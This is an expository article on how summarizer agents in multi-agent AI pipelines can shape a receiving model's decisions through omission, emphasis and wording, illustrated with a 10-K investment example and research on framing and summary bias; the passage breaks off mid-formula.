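# The framing power of summarizer agents in hierarchical AI pipelines

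## Where summarizer agents sit in a pipeline

In a hierarchical AI pipeline, several language models divide a task, and some of them read material so that others do not have to. A model that does this reading is a *summarizer agent*. It condenses a long *source*, such as a set of documents, search results, a conversation or other agents' reports, into a summary. The *receiver* is the model, or sometimes the person, that decides or acts on the summary, usually without opening the source. The summarizer agent has to choose what to keep and what to stress, and that choice can change the receiver's decision even when every sentence in the summary is true. The summarizer's *framing power* is how much the choice can change that decision.

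A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones and average about three quarters of a word in English. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and its own output. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a request for an action, such as searching the web or opening a file. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the context window, and the model reads it before writing the next request. Every page the agent opens takes up space, so long tasks fill the window quickly.

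When a request no longer fits in the context window, the model's provider rejects it and the session stalls, according to Docker, a software company whose tools developers use to run agents. Docker's agents therefore condense their own sessions at 90 percent of the window. *Compaction overview*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives a second reason to condense. Response quality falls as a conversation grows, even before it reaches the limit, a decline researchers call "context rot". A larger window delays the stall but does little to prevent this decline. Condensing also reduces cost, since each later step has to process whatever the earlier steps left in the window.

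An investment firm might use agents to screen shares. The *orchestrator*, the agent at the top of the hierarchy, has to decide whether the firm should invest in a maker of industrial pumps. It gives a worker agent the company's latest 10-K, the annual report that listed American companies file with the securities regulator. The report is 150 pages long, or about 100,000 tokens. The good figures, a 14 percent rise in revenue and a wider profit margin, appear near the front. The notes toward the back show that one customer accounts for 38 percent of revenue and that this customer's contract ends in eight months. The worker reads the whole report and sends up a 300-word summary, and the orchestrator makes its decision from that summary.

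### Workers reporting to an orchestrator

The pump case is an example of the most familiar arrangement. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a post from June 2025, the company's engineers describe a research product built this way. The models have changed since, but the sequence is still a good guide:

1. A user's question goes to a lead agent, the orchestrator. It makes a plan and saves the plan outside its window, because the system truncates anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
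2. The lead agent writes a task for each of several subagents, with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and boundaries.
3. Each subagent searches in its own window, judges what it finds, searches again, and returns its findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings. It either sends out more subagents or stops and writes the report.
5. A separate citation agent takes the report and the documents and finds the passage that supports each claim.

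Only the subagents read the sources before the lead agent reaches its conclusion, which it bases on their findings. The citation agent goes back to the documents later, to find support for claims already in the report. If no subagent reported the expiring contract, the report contains no claim about it for the citation agent to check.

A worker of this kind chooses which sources to open as well as what to report from them. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its subagents consistently chose content farms, whose pages are written to rank well in search engines, over lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs. A lead agent that saw only the summarized findings would have had trouble detecting this preference.

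Lead agents also condense information when they pass tasks down to subagents. A subagent's only information about the user's request is what the lead agent includes in the task. When early lead agents gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Programming tools now routinely use the same design. In the current documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic recommends a subagent when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents. The subagent works in its own context and "returns only the summary". Subagents can start their own subagents, so the main agent may read a summary of summaries. Users can also route the work to faster, cheaper models.

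### A small model condensing documents for a larger one

Cost is the main motive for a simpler arrangement, in which a small model reads everything and a large one reads only the small one's notes. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, call the small model a compressor and the large one a predictor. The compressor receives a source X and a question, and writes a summary Z. The predictor reads Z and produces an answer Y. They write the process as a chain:

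X → Z → Y

The answer (Y) depends on the source (X) only through the summary (Z), so it cannot carry more information about the source than the summary does. Information theory writes this limit as I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A more capable predictor may reason better about the summary or guess well from general knowledge, but it cannot recover a contract date that the compressor left out. He and colleagues varied the size of both models and found that accuracy depended far more on the compressor than on the predictor, which fits this limit.

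Developers accept the ceiling because of the savings. In a research pipeline by He and colleagues, one predictor combined the notes of several compressors small enough to run on a laptop. The pipeline kept 99 percent of a leading model's accuracy at 26 percent of the cost. One of their test collections pairs questions with 10-K filings and similar reports, which is close to the pump case.

Developers also stack summarization steps. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's behavior changed while it trained on Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation. Each game record was about 50,000 tokens long. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, summarized each record in about 10,000 tokens, then condensed each batch of 36 summaries into a single summary of about 10,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger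 model, read the 50 batch summaries and proposed hypotheses about the training.

The pipeline reduced each batch from about 1.8 million tokens of play to 10,000, a ratio of 180 to 1, and Opus never received the games themselves. The researchers had told Flash to emphasize diplomatic exchanges, strategic decisions and anomalous behavior, so their prompt, two steps earlier in the pipeline, strongly influenced what kinds of change Opus could detect.

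### An agent compacting its own history

A summarizer and its receiver can also be the same agent at different times. Compaction replaces an agent's earlier context with a summary so that the agent can keep working within its token limit. Anthropic's *Compaction*, an earlier page on the feature, describes the steps most clearly. When the conversation passes a set length, by default 150,000 tokens, the model writes a summary of it. The system puts the summary into a marked block and, from the next request onward, drops every message before the block.

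Compaction replaces the source in an agent's context window with a summary. Suppose the firm uses no worker, and a single agent reads the pump maker's 10-K and then months of trade news. When the window fills, the filing is among the oldest material, so the agent summarizes it. By the time the agent decides, it has only 300 words on the filing, as the orchestrator did, except that it wrote them itself. Anthropic now lets developers keep the most recent turns word for word, which preserves the latest news but not the filing.

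What survives depends heavily on the prompt used to request the summary. In the default prompt on that earlier page, Anthropic asks the model for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and warns it that the raw history may no longer be accessible. The prompt doesn't mention the user's standing instructions, which an agent can lose in compaction as easily as it loses a fact. Developers can substitute their own prompt, and sometimes a different summarizer too. In the testing framework documented in *Compaction*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the agent's own model writes the summary unless the developer names another.

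Anthropic's summary is text that a person can read. OpenAI's system instead returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and that the company describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A developer therefore cannot compare it with the original by reading it. When compaction runs automatically, OpenAI's system uses fixed rules rather than the model's judgment to preserve tools that a developer added mid-conversation and to restate the latest settings.

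### What the handoff message contains

"Summary" covers several quite different messages. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, compared five common ways of passing an agent's output to the next agent, then proposed a structured record of their own. One of the five, "concise generation", simply runs the model without its long reasoning phase, so that it writes less. The others differ in what they contain:

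| Kind of message | What the receiver gets | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Everything the worker wrote, including its reasoning | Thousands of words of working notes |
| Brief summary | A short free-form account | A paragraph on growth, margins and perhaps the main risk |
| Conclusion only | The final answer | "Invest. Moderate risk." |
| Artifact only | The work product, without explanation | A completed risk table |
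| Structured record | Separate fields for the action taken, the evidence and the result | "Read the 10-K; one customer is 38 percent of revenue, contract ends in eight months; invest only if it renews" |

The full transcript gives the orchestrator more information, but it is still the worker's account of the filing. Any fact the worker left out of its notes is missing from the transcript too.

Huang and colleagues tested the messages in two settings: a fixed line of four agents (planner, critic, refiner and solver) and a pair of agents that each held half of the paragraphs needed to answer a question. Full transcripts used the most tokens in the line of four and rarely gave the best results in either setting. Conclusions alone did fairly well in the line, where each agent could tell from the fixed order of roles how to use the message. They did much worse in the pair, because each agent needed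 the evidence the other had seen. Brief summaries gave inconsistent results. The structured record matched or beat the rival systems in their comparison while using 38.7 percent fewer tokens on average.

These were small open models answering questions with known answers, so the exact ranking may not hold for current systems. But the split-evidence result is the relevant one for the pump case, because the orchestrator has the investment question and the worker has the filing. The orchestrator can't tell from "Moderate risk" whether it would have used the same words.

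### Uncertainty absorption

Organization theorists described this problem in human hierarchies long before language models. March and Simon (1993) call it *uncertainty absorption* in *Organizations*, first published in 1958. Someone close to the evidence draws an inference from it and passes on only the inference. The next person treats the inference as a fact and builds on it. Doubts that were plain at the bottom disappear on the way up, and whoever drew the inference gains influence, whatever their formal rank. Huber (1986), in *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval*, makes the related point that the "information environment", the picture of the world that reaches decision makers as information, determines their choices.

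This closely matches the pump case. The worker turns a customer concentration of 38 percent and an eight-month deadline into "moderate risk", and the orchestrator weighs that phrase. The orchestrator formally makes the decision, but the worker may have already determined it by choosing the word "moderate".

The analogy is weaker on who does the absorbing. A firm often has good reason to let the person nearest the evidence draw the inference, since that person tends to be the specialist, but in a compressor-predictor pipeline the model nearest the evidence is usually the less capable one. A manager who has worked with an analyst for years also learns which of the analyst's adjectives to discount. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes subagents as starting fresh each time, so the orchestrator has little record to judge them by.

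An orchestrator can also check a report much faster than a chief executive can. An executive who doubts a report may have to assign someone to investigate for a week, while an orchestrator with access to the file can search the 10-K for "customer" in seconds. Anthropic encourages designs that preserve this access by having subagents save their full work to files and pass the lead agent a short reference, which limits what its engineers call the "game of telephone". This ease of checking is probably the strongest reason not to apply March and Simon's picture unchanged to AI pipelines.

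But the orchestrator needs a reason to look, and the summary is often the only thing in its window that could provide one. If the 300 words never mention customers, nothing prompts the orchestrator to search for them. Routinely reopening every source would fill the window again. After compaction, the agent may be unable to look because the system has dropped the older messages. It can reread them only if a developer kept a copy and gave it a tool to access that copy.

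## What framing means when every sentence is true

In the pump case, the worker can influence the orchestrator's decision without writing a false sentence. It can choose among equivalent wordings of a fact, and it can choose which facts to report and how prominently. Researchers call both framing, but they work differently, and a careful receiver can resist only the first.

### The same facts in different words

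*Equivalence framing* means describing the same facts in logically equivalent words. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the best-known demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine an approaching disease that was expected to kill 600 people. Each student chose between a program with a certain result and a gamble. One group read about the outcomes in terms of lives saved, and the other read about the same outcomes in terms of deaths.

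| Wording | Certain program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | Saves 200 people. Chosen by 72 percent | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Chosen by 28 percent |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people die. Chosen by 22 percent | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die. Chosen by 78 percent |

Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400, and the certain program and the gamble both save 200 people on average. Yet most students chose the certain program when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people often avoid risk when the outcomes look like gains and accept it when they look like losses.

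Later experiments mostly found the effect again, but smaller. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a 2014 project, retested 13 psychological effects on 36 samples. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that the project's estimate of the effect in the disease problem was 53 to 67 percent of the original size. In the autumn of 2020, Gaines also asked 1,000 Americans a version about COVID rules and found a gap of only about 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications during the pandemic did find a clear effect.

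The psychologist David Mandel raised a different doubt, that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, in which case the two versions are not equivalent. In *Exactly*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) reran the problem with more precise wording and still found the effect.

Even strictly equivalent sentences can carry different information. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, gives the example of a policy that two-thirds of voters support and one-third oppose. A speaker who mentions the supporters hints at approving of the policy, and a listener can reasonably use the hint. Similarly, the worker in the pump case can write that one customer accounts for 38 percent of revenue or that the others account for 62 percent. An orchestrator that reads the second version might infer that the worker considered the customer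 base broad enough. If the worker merely copied management's phrasing, the choice of wording is not evidence of what the worker thought.

### A different selection from the same source

*Emphasis framing* makes some true considerations more prominent than others. The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) gives the usual definition in *Framing*: to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a way that promotes a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgment or remedy. Salient information is noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Writers can make a point more salient by placing it prominently, repeating it, or tying it to familiar symbols. Entman argues that omissions may matter as much as inclusions, because readers can hardly weigh an interpretation they know little about.

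A worker can also frame without omitting anything important. For example, it might put the customer's 38 percent share and the contract's end date in the last line, after five sentences on growth. Entman describes journalists doing much the same when they include scattered opposing facts but leave the dominant frame unchallenged. A summary can therefore contain most of the important material, which is called high *coverage*, and still be heavily framed. How much this matters depends on the reader. Entman notes that a single mention in an obscure place can stand out if it fits ideas the reader already holds. An orchestrator told to reject companies that rely on one customer would probably notice the last line.

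Order alone can shift answers. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, recounts a survey that asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to report the news as they saw it. 36 percent said yes, but the figure rose to 73 percent among people who had first answered whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Although the question itself was unchanged, Druckman places the effect closer to emphasis framing than to equivalence framing, because the earlier question brought even-handedness to mind. By that reasoning, a worker that reports the same ten facts in a different order also uses emphasis framing.

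Emphasis framing accounts for about nine in ten of the frames in political experiments, according to a review that Brugman cites. In a classic study, *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed people one of two local news stories about the same Ku Klux Klan rally. Those who saw the story about free speech expressed more tolerance for the Klan than those who saw the story about disruption of public order.

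Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behavior, and small effects in more realistic studies where frames competed. Citizens often hear several sides of an issue, but an orchestrator that gives each document to a single worker gets only one account of it, a situation closer to the experiments without competition. These experiments tested people, so they give little idea of how strongly a language model would react.

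Some scholars would rather not call emphasis framing "framing". Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar point out that it changes the content of a message, so it overlaps with persuasion and with agenda-setting, the media's influence over which issues people consider important. That is a good reason for psychologists to study equivalence framing separately. In a pipeline, though, emphasis framing is harder to resist than equivalence framing because it changes the content. Someone who switches programs when "200 saved" becomes "400 die" is being inconsistent, and a more careful reader would not switch. An orchestrator that reads about growth but not about the expiring contract may reason well from what it has and still invest.

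### Fabrication, random loss and open argument

A summary can frame its source and still be *faithful*, meaning that the source supports everything in it. Checking its sentences against the source will therefore find no error, although the same check would catch a fabrication, such as a worker reporting a three-year contract when the filing gives eight months.

Loss is random when the missing material doesn't tend to favor one conclusion. *Selective omission* means leaving out material in a pattern that does favor one conclusion, whatever the intent. A program that cuts the 10-K off after 20,000 tokens omits selectively even though it has no aim, because it keeps the growth figures at the front and drops the customer notes at the back. Entman's account of framing likewise covers unconscious choices as well as deliberate ones.

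In open argument, the writer states which side they are arguing. If the orchestrator assigns one worker the best case for investing and another the best case against, each report will be as selective as any biased summary, but the orchestrator can allow for that because it assigned the sides. A one-sided selection labeled "Summary" is a problem because the label doesn't disclose the side.

Some cases are harder to classify as framing or fabrication. Suppose the filing adds that management expects the large customer to renew, subject to a price review. A summary that says "Management expects the customer to renew" is framing, because it drops the caveat but is still true. "The customer will renew" is fabrication, since it states as fact what the filing gives only as an expectation. A workable test is whether the source supports the sentence as a competent reader would understand it.

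The test leaves some cases unclear. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares two summaries of one news article about meat in South Africa. The human-written summary reports that a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in burgers and sausages. A model's summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Pastorino and Moosavi accept that both can be compatible with the facts and label only the model's summary as framed. But whether "growing" is framing or fabrication depends on what the article reported about the scandal's spread.

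A fair summary of a one-sided source raises a different problem. If the worker reads only the company's press release and condenses it accurately, the summary will be as optimistic as the release. The worker has not framed the release, since the bias was introduced earlier, when someone chose it as the source. If the worker also read an analyst's critical report and left it out, that is selective omission, because the *source* includes everything the summarizer read. The orchestrator may make the same bad investment either way, but the first case calls for a better search and the second for a better summary. Naming the source helps in both cases, since an orchestrator that reads "according to the company" can see where the optimism comes from.

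The receiver may also have requested the omission. If the orchestrator requests only the growth figures, a worker that leaves out the customer has followed its instructions. The orchestrator can at least infer from its request that it has read nothing about risk. It can't infer this when the restriction comes from a developer's prompt that it never sees. Even when the orchestrator made the request itself, it had no information about how much the excluded material mattered. A sensible worker might answer the request and add that the filing contains a serious risk.

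### Whether a summary can be neutral

It would be convenient to compare every framed summary with a neutral one. A simple argument suggests that no neutral summary exists:

1. A summary has a length budget, so the summarizer has to select.
2. Selecting requires a standard of importance.
3. What counts as important depends on the summary's purpose.

Any summary therefore favors some purposes over others.

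Much of this argument appears in *Automatic summarising* (1998), a position paper by the computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones. It defines a summary as a reduction of the source "by selection and/or generalisation on what is important". Sparck Jones ranks purpose first among the factors that shape a summary. Purpose covers the situation in which someone will use the summary, its audience and its use. She regards the general-purpose summary as an *ignis fatuus*, a misleading goal. Even a summary meant only to reflect its source rests on hidden assumptions, such as that its readers know as much about the subject as the source's readers did. *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* (2018) similarly describes summarization as "a lossy semantic compression depending on background knowledge".

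Each step is open to objection. A length budget doesn't always force a selection. Sparck Jones mentions banking telexes, which are short enough for a system to reasonably process nearly all their facts. Long documents contain repetition that a summarizer can cut while losing little. A summarizer can also generalize, as in "six findings support the claim and six count against it", which covers twelve findings in one line. But that line depends on the summarizer's judgment that the findings are equally strong. And no 300-word summary will include everything that some reader might need from a 150-page filing.

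A program could select sentences without any standard of importance by picking them at random. Over many summaries it would favor neither side, but any single summary might be badly lopsided. A more useful approach takes the standard from the source, for instance by keeping sentences that contain the author's most frequent terms. Sparck Jones calls this approach *open* because the developer doesn't decide in advance which content matters. But the summary then reflects the author's priorities, which in a 10-K are the company's own.

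Readers' purposes overlap, so a summary can serve many readers well even if it doesn't serve all of them. An investor, a lender and an employee, for example, would all want to know that the pump maker could lose 38 percent of its revenue.

The argument is weakest when someone has asked a specific question. The orchestrator's question about the 10-K was whether the firm should invest, so a fact matters to the extent that it would change the answer. A summary is then neutral, for that question and that receiver, if the receiver would make the same decision from the summary as from the full source. Such a summary may omit nearly everything in the filing.

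This objection largely succeeds. The argument shows only that no summary is neutral for every purpose, not that every summary pushes its reader toward an answer. Still, the summarizer has considerable discretion even when the question is stated. "Should we invest?" doesn't specify whether the firm plans to hold the shares for six months or ten years, and the expiring contract matters far more over one period than the other. The summarizer also has to predict which facts would change the receiver's mind, so it makes part of the decision itself.

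A precise question can create blind spots too. Sparck Jones describes *closed* systems, which look only for kinds of information that someone specified in advance, under the motto "what you know is what you get". Such a system can fill in every field correctly and still miss the most important thing in the document because nobody created a field for it.

Entman is more pessimistic about fair framing in politics. If one presentation of an issue wins 40 percent approval and others win 50 and 60 percent, finding the public's "real" opinion would require agreement on which presentation was most accurate, fair and complete, and rival politicians are unlikely to agree on that. A pipeline usually has a user or developer with the authority to settle the question, so neutrality is easier to define there than in a national debate. People can also apply a rough notion of neutrality without a full theory.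 In Pastorino and Moosavi's study, experts labeled 320 news summaries as framed or not framed. Their labels had an agreement score of 0.62 with the majority votes of three language models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Measuring framing power

Framing power depends on the source, the question, the receiver and the length budget. To measure it, a researcher gives the receiver the same summary many times and records how often it makes each decision. The result is a decision distribution, such as 80 percent "invest" and 20 percent "decline". The researcher then repeats the test with a different true summary of the same source. *Total variation distance* gives the gap between the two distributions, P and Q:

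TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(d) − Q(d)|

The sum runs over every possible decision d. When one decision loses probability, others gain the same amount in total, so the formula halves the sum to avoid counting the change twice. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no decision in common. In the disease problem, the share choosing the certain program fell from 0.72 to 0.22 and the share choosing the gamble rose from 0.28 to 0.78, so the distance is ½ × (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) omits the half in its tests of language models, so its distances are twice as large.

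Framing power is the largest distance that any two permitted summaries can produce:

F = max TV(P_s, P_t)

Here s and t can be any summaries that are true to the source and fit the budget, and P_s is the receiver's decision distribution after reading s. Because s and t may differ in wording, order or content, the definition covers both equivalence and emphasis framing. Nobody can test every possible summary of a 10-K, so a researcher searches for two that produce very different decision distributions. The distance between those distributions is a lower bound on F.

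Under this definition, raising the word limit never reduces framing power. Every summary that fits in 300 words also fits in 1,000, so the summarizer keeps all its old options and gains new ones. The extra length helps only if the summarizer uses it well or someone adds a requirement, such as reporting the main evidence on both sides.

Framing power describes what a summarizer could do. What it actually does is a separate quantity, the distance between the receiver's decisions from the full source and its decisions from the summary it received:

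actual shift = TV(P_source, P_summary)

A summarizer with great framing power may cause no shift because it chose a balanced summary. A large shift can also occur when framing power is zero. If a conclusion rests on a long calculation that no 300-word summary can convey, every permitted summary may lead the receiver to the same wrong answer. In that case, the word limit causes the shift.

The actual shift is the difference between what a receiver decided and what it would have decided with fuller information. Druckman explains that many definitions of manipulation depend on what a person would have preferred with better information, which researchers usually can't find out. When the receiver is a model, they often can, by giving a fresh copy of it the whole source. The copy's decision may be wrong, since the model may read a long document badly, but comparing the two decisions shows what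 the summary changed.

### Twelve findings, three reported

A small example shows how much selection alone can change a reader's belief, even when the wording is neutral. A source contains twelve findings about a claim, such as that a company's new pump will outsell its old one. Each finding is favorable with probability 2/3 if the claim is true and 1/3 if it is false, and the findings are independent given whether the claim is true. Each favorable finding therefore doubles the odds that the claim is true, and each unfavorable one halves them. Six of the twelve are favorable. A reader who starts at even odds and sees all twelve ends at 50 percent, because the six doublings and six halvings cancel.

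Suppose the summarizer can list at most three findings, and it lists three favorable ones, all true. A trusting reader, which treats the findings as if they had not been selected for being favorable, doubles the odds three times, to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89 percent. Three unfavorable findings would have lowered the odds to 1 to 8, or 11 percent.

How much framing power this amounts to depends on how the reader turns belief into action:

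- A reader that accepts the claim with a probability equal to its belief gives a framing power of 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78 over lists of up to three findings. The summarizer that lists three favorable ones causes an actual shift of 0.89 − 0.50 = 0.39.
- A reader that accepts any claim above 50 percent would always accept after the favorable list and always reject after the unfavorable one. The framing power is 1.
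- A reader that requires 95 percent would reject the claim after either list. The framing power is 0, even though the reader's belief has moved just as far.

The summarizer could also have listed one favorable and one unfavorable finding and omitted the other ten. That summary would have been neutral on the question, because the reader would have stayed at 50 percent, the same answer it would have reached from all twelve.

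Random selection also produces errors, but they don't consistently favor one side. Three findings drawn at random from the twelve would all be favorable in one draw out of eleven, on average. For the reader whose decisions match its beliefs, the average size of the shift would be about 0.21, and it would be upward as often as downward. Across many such sources, these errors would tend to cancel out, whereas the errors from a summarizer that always picks favorable findings would add up in one direction.

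A reader who knows how the summarizer selects findings can do much better than the trusting one. Suppose it knows that there were twelve findings and that the summarizer lists three favorable ones whenever three exist. The reader then learns from the list only that at least three of the twelve were favorable. The chance of that is 99.9 percent if the claim is true and 81.9 percent if it is false. The odds that the claim is true therefore rise by a factor of 0.999 / 0.819, or about 1.22, which moves the reader's belief from 50 percent to about 55 percent. Formal theories of persuasion start from readers who allow for the sender's strategy.

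The knowing reader avoids most of the error but gets little information from the summary. It also needs to know how many findings the summarizer read and how it chose among them, which summaries often leave out. The summary could contain the same three sentences however many findings there were. If the summarizer had read only three, 89 percent would have been the right answer. With thirty, at least three would almost certainly be favorable whether the claim was true or false, so the reader should stay at about 50 percent.

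## What language-model summaries leave out and stress by default

Most summarizer agents get a plain instruction, such as "summarize this report", from someone who wants no particular slant, but they still leave some things out and stress others. As in the example of the twelve findings, the errors add up over many summaries only if those choices have a consistent direction. Researchers have looked for one in summaries of news, product reviews, science, public consultations, parliamentary debates and video. They found omissions and added emphasis in all of these, but a consistent direction in only some.

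### Framing in news summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi, whose benchmark includes the "growing scandal" summary, collected 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, from GPT-2 and other early models to GPT-4 and Claude. None of the systems was newer than 2024. The human-written summaries in the collection are one sentence long, so their writers had to be very selective. Three OpenAI models labeled every summary as a jury.

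The jury makes mistakes, so Pastorino and Moosavi corrected for them using the experts' labels. Experts agreed with 77.8 percent of the jury's "framed" labels. They also found framing in 16.3 percent of the summaries that the jury had labeled "not framed". If the jury flags a share r of a system's summaries, the corrected framing rate is

framing rate = 0.778r + 0.163(1 − r)

The correction shrinks the differences between systems, because a system that the jury never flagged would still score 16.3 percent and one that it always flagged would score only 77.8 percent.

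Large models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama framed their summaries more often than small ones did. By the same measure, the people who wrote the BBC summaries framed about 53 percent of those on political news and 31 percent of those on health and science. Nearly all the more capable models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many exceeded it on health and science.

The comparison with people is less reliable than the one between models. The experts checked the jury's labels only on model-written summaries, and the jury may make different mistakes on human writing. Small models also have low rates partly because their writing is poor, and a garbled sentence can hardly express an interpretation.

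The labels don't record the direction of the framing, so a summary that exaggerates a scandal and one that plays it down both count as framed. The benchmark therefore shows that models often add an interpretation, but not whether they tend to alarm readers or reassure them.

### Changes in tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) tracked the direction in which summaries changed the sentiment of their sources. They had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, 21.86 percent of summaries were classified differently from their sources in this early version of the study, whose figures the researchers later revised.

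They concluded that models tend to play down praise in product reviews, because the most common change there was from positive to neutral. Adding up all the changes in each direction gives a more balanced picture:

| Model | Reviews: more negative | Reviews: more positive | Interviews: more negative | Interviews: more positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.1% | 7.9% | 10.6% | 14.2% |
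| Llama-3-8B | 8.0% | 6.5% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3% | 7.6% | 10.1% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 23.8% | 10.7% | 9.8% | 16.4% |

Of the four models, only Phi-3-mini made reviews clearly more negative. For the other three, positive and negative shifts nearly cancelled out. All four made interviews somewhat more positive on balance, mostly by turning negative ones neutral.

A more consistent pattern in the reviews is a shift toward a neutral tone. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 11.3 percent of summaries moved from positive or negative to neutral, and only 3.1 percent moved the other way. Some of this difference may reflect the sources, since a collection with few neutral reviews gives a model few chances to move away from neutral. GPT-4o-mini's errors also count as changes of tone, even when the summary's tone matches the source's.

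If the pull is real, its effect depends on the source. It would weaken a warning about the pump maker's largest customer as readily as praise for the company's margins. All four models are old or small by current standards, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a summarizer a firm would use now.

### Research findings stated too broadly

Summaries of science have a clearer bias, which is toward overgeneralizing. Suppose a filing reports that a new pump used less energy at two test sites over six weeks. A summary that says "The new pump uses less energy" drops the sites and the period and turns a past result into a general rule. It claims more than the tests established, even though it reads like a harmless shortening.

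In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied overgeneralization in language-model summaries, and later researchers cite their work as evidence that language models are prone to it. According to the article *The summary that ate the caveat*, instructing the models to be precise made them drop more qualifications.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and checked how current models described the existing research on them. When asked for a judgment, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98 percent of the questions as unstudied, but only 8 percent of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Instead, the answers overstated what related papers had established and made open questions sound partly studied.

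All six leading systems tested had such a gap, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. Zyskind also gave 22 models the same papers. The more capable models judged the questions more accurately but had larger gaps, so better models may not remove the problem.

The models tended to leave out that a question had not been studied, rather than miss that it had. When Zyskind supplied papers that did answer a question, the models correctly identified it as studied in 88 to 100 percent of ordinary answers. In a pipeline, an orchestrator might ask a worker what is known about how a new pump performs in salt water. It could receive a paragraph on three related tests and conclude that the question was largely settled, even though the worker would have answered "no" if asked directly whether anyone had tested the pump in salt water.

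Zyskind's test covers reports on a body of research, which isn't quite the same as condensing one document. But research subagents write this kind of report.

### Rare and conflicting opinions

*The summary that ate the caveat* cites FABLES, a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, for the finding that between a third and two-thirds of book summaries omitted key events. This figure doesn't show whether the summaries favored some kinds of content over others. Such a bias is easier to study when a source combines contributions from many people, because researchers can compare whose contributions the summaries keep.

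*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines public consultations, in which officials may need a short account of thousands of comments. The researchers collected 1,000 American opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They had 18 models summarize them, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. They identified minority opinions in two ways:

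- **By asking.** Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes scored lower than the rest, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.
- **By measuring.** A program converted each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning and picked out those farthest from their neighbors. These unusual opinions scored lower by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, on average.

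As a control, the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of the same relative sizes. The gap fell to 0.001 or 0.002, so unequal group sizes didn't cause the original gaps.

The gaps are small, and the scoring leaves some doubt about them. A single judge, a small model trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored all 18 summarizers. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, though this was well above the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model. If the judge gives low scores to vague or unusual opinions whatever the summary contains, every summarizer will appear to neglect them. The random control can't rule this out, because random groups contain ordinary opinions in the same proportion.

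It's also unclear how much space a rare opinion deserves. One of the unusual opinions came from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha, and a good human summarizer with 1,000 comments to read would probably omit it too. A lone warning that a tariff would close a particular factory would be just as rare, but an official might need to read it. A summarizer that selects opinions by how common they are will treat the two alike.

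Summaries can leave out disagreement even when neither side is small. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) used film reviews. Critics directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing, in about 40 percent of the films. A summary that says critics liked the pacing may report a consensus that doesn't exist.

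Some strong models, including GPT-5 and Qwen-14B, handled these disagreements reasonably well when they combined the reviews themselves. Smaller or differently trained models did much worse. Aghaebe and colleagues then moved the decision out of the summarizer. A model first extracted each critic's verdict on each aspect, and a program calculated the overall verdict, ω, that disagreed least with the critics' opinions, K₁ to Kₙ:

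choose ω to minimize f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

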